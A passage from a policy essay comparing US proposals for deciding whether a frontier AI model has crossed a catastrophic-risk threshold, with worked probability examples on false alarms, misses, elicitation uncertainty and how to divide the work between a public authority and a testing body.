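| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after CAISI reports | Its own view of the risk | Nobody before release, though people harmed might sue later |
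| Anthropic's framework with cabined discretion | In effect the evaluator, since the agency can only follow up | Whether the risk is "significant" after safeguards | The developer, if the agency seeks a remedy |
| Great American AI Act draft | The developer, after a licensed assessor reports | Whether its safeguards are "acceptable" | Attorneys general, but only over breaches of the Act |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, if the case seems urgent; otherwise the developer | Whether the risk is catastrophic and imminent | The developer, at a hearing and later in court |
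| Executive Order 14409 with the Federation's assessors | Cleared federal agencies | A classified threshold | Nobody, under the order itself |

OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer release the model the next day, as long as it published the 16% and explained why it went ahead. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency that thought 16% far too high would have no grounds to act if the evaluator disagreed. Under the executive order, a finding of "crossed" would only lead to a request for early access, so the agencies could err on the side of caution.

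None of the proposals specifies what to do when there is a 16% chance that a model has crossed the threshold. The FRONTIER Act comes closest, because it defines safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion a year to the public and, if it has crossed, adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is 0.16 × 0.001 × $500 billion, or $80 million a year, so the safeguards would be acceptable. They would still be acceptable at a 57% chance of crossing, where the expected harm is $285 million a year.

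But if the added chance of an attack is 1 in 50, the expected harm at 16% is $1.6 billion and the model fails. Whether the model passes depends much more on the chance of an attack than on the test. That chance is the number experts disagree about most, and it probably can't be determined scientifically. A licensed assessor would have to choose it, even though the bill largely protects assessors from being sued if they are wrong.

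Under this definition, a very popular model could also carry more catastrophic risk than a niche one and still be "acceptable", because its benefits are larger. Some people will find that sensible, while others will think that nobody should have to bear a risk of mass death because a product is useful to someone else. Congress, rather than an assessor, should decide between these views.

Neither Anthropic's framework nor the FRONTIER Act gives the people who might be harmed a procedure for contesting a clearance, which leaves a gap in the last column of the table. Suppose 100 models each have a 16% chance of having crossed the threshold. An authority that restricted them all would make about 84 false alarms, and the developer of each of those models would have a reason to appeal. An authority that cleared them all would make about 16 misses, and no developer would complain. Appeals would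 therefore correct false alarms but not misses, which are more dangerous.

Legislators could partly fix this by letting an outside evaluator or a state attorney general request a second assessment. The FRONTIER Act already lets a Commerce official order one from a licensed assessor to "reproduce or validate" an earlier result, but only for the largest developers. This provision is the closest in the bill to the measurement view, and Congress could easily extend it.

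### Overreach, delay and small developers

Critics of stronger powers worry most that they will be used arbitrarily. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a process with unknown standards and contested legal authority is unlikely to make anyone reliably safer. They suspect that getting through the process in June depended at least as much on good relations with the government as on safety. They also warn that developers who discover a danger may keep quiet if the likely response is a ban.

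These are good objections to what happened in June, but they apply less to a power with published criteria, deadlines and court review. The worry about silence applies to any design with penalties. Mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection would help, and most of the proposals include some version of both. A government with no power to stop a model would get more cooperation, but could do little with what it learned.

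Delay is a more serious problem, because it also postpones a model's benefits, including help for people who fix software flaws. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also point out that neither the government nor private evaluators are ready to test models at scale before release. If Congress required approval for every release now, developers would probably wait for a mediocre assessment. These are reasons to limit any veto to the few most capable models and to fund the testing body first.

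Small developers have reason to fear that large ones will shape the rules. Khan compares mandatory audits and evaluations to a toll that start-ups must pay to enter the frontier market. Under the FRONTIER Act's tiered requirements, which address this concern, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed assessor.

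A company's income is a poor indicator of how dangerous its model is. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it lets officials raise that number but not lower it. With better algorithms, a dangerous model could therefore be trained with fewer operations, and the Secretary's emergency power would not cover it. Anthropic proposes a threshold of 10^25 operations and suggests that one based on capabilities may make sense later. A capability threshold would track danger more closely, but someone would have to decide whether a model had crossed it just to find out whether the law applied.

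Weaker powers also have critics. When the draft Great American AI Act came out, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A rival bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A shutdown order can't recall published weights, so the decision to release them most needs an authority in place beforehand.

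### Where to divide the work

The most defensible division gives the judgments to a public authority and the measurement to a separate testing body. Before testing, the authority would choose the threat model, the baseline, the amount of elicitation and the decision rule, after hearing from security agencies and the public. The testing body would then run the tests and report the results with their uncertainty. The authority would decide whether the model had crossed the threshold and publish its reasons. It could keep the test questions and some of the intelligence secret, but not the threshold or the decision rule.

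For most models, the decision would work much like a measurement. If the score is far from the threshold under every reasonable assumption, the authority only has to confirm the result, and a developer that objects can ask another laboratory to repeat the test. For borderline models, the authority's judgment matters, and it needs enough technical staff to know what to ask for.

Suppose the authority responded to the 16% chance of a crossing by ordering four times as many test tasks. The standard uncertainty would fall from 4 points to 2. If the score stayed at 46%, the chance of a crossing would drop to about 2%. But with the elicitation correction, which is itself uncertain by 4 points, the chance would be about 59%, almost the same as before the extra tasks. The uncorrected result would look conclusive, but it would still be unclear whether the model had crossed the threshold. The authority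 should instead have asked for a more determined attempt to get the model to perform well.

A testing body that reported only "16%" would have hidden that choice from the authority. An official who has never tested a model may not see why the elicitation correction matters, which is a reason to give the authority some experts of its own, even if it leaves the testing to others.

The split also has to work quickly. An authority can restrict a model provisionally while the testers finish, provided the restriction ends on a fixed date unless the authority justifies it. The FRONTIER Act has such a limit, and Anthropic suggests a version in which a court must confirm the restriction. OpenAI's blueprint also has a deadline, but once it passes, the developer may release the model even if the government hasn't finished testing it. If a model has a 16% chance of having crossed the threshold, extending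 the tests briefly when it hasn't crossed would usually do less harm than releasing it when it has. The earlier rule that treats a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm would justify even a full restriction at that probability, and a full restriction is probably more burdensome than a few extra weeks of testing.
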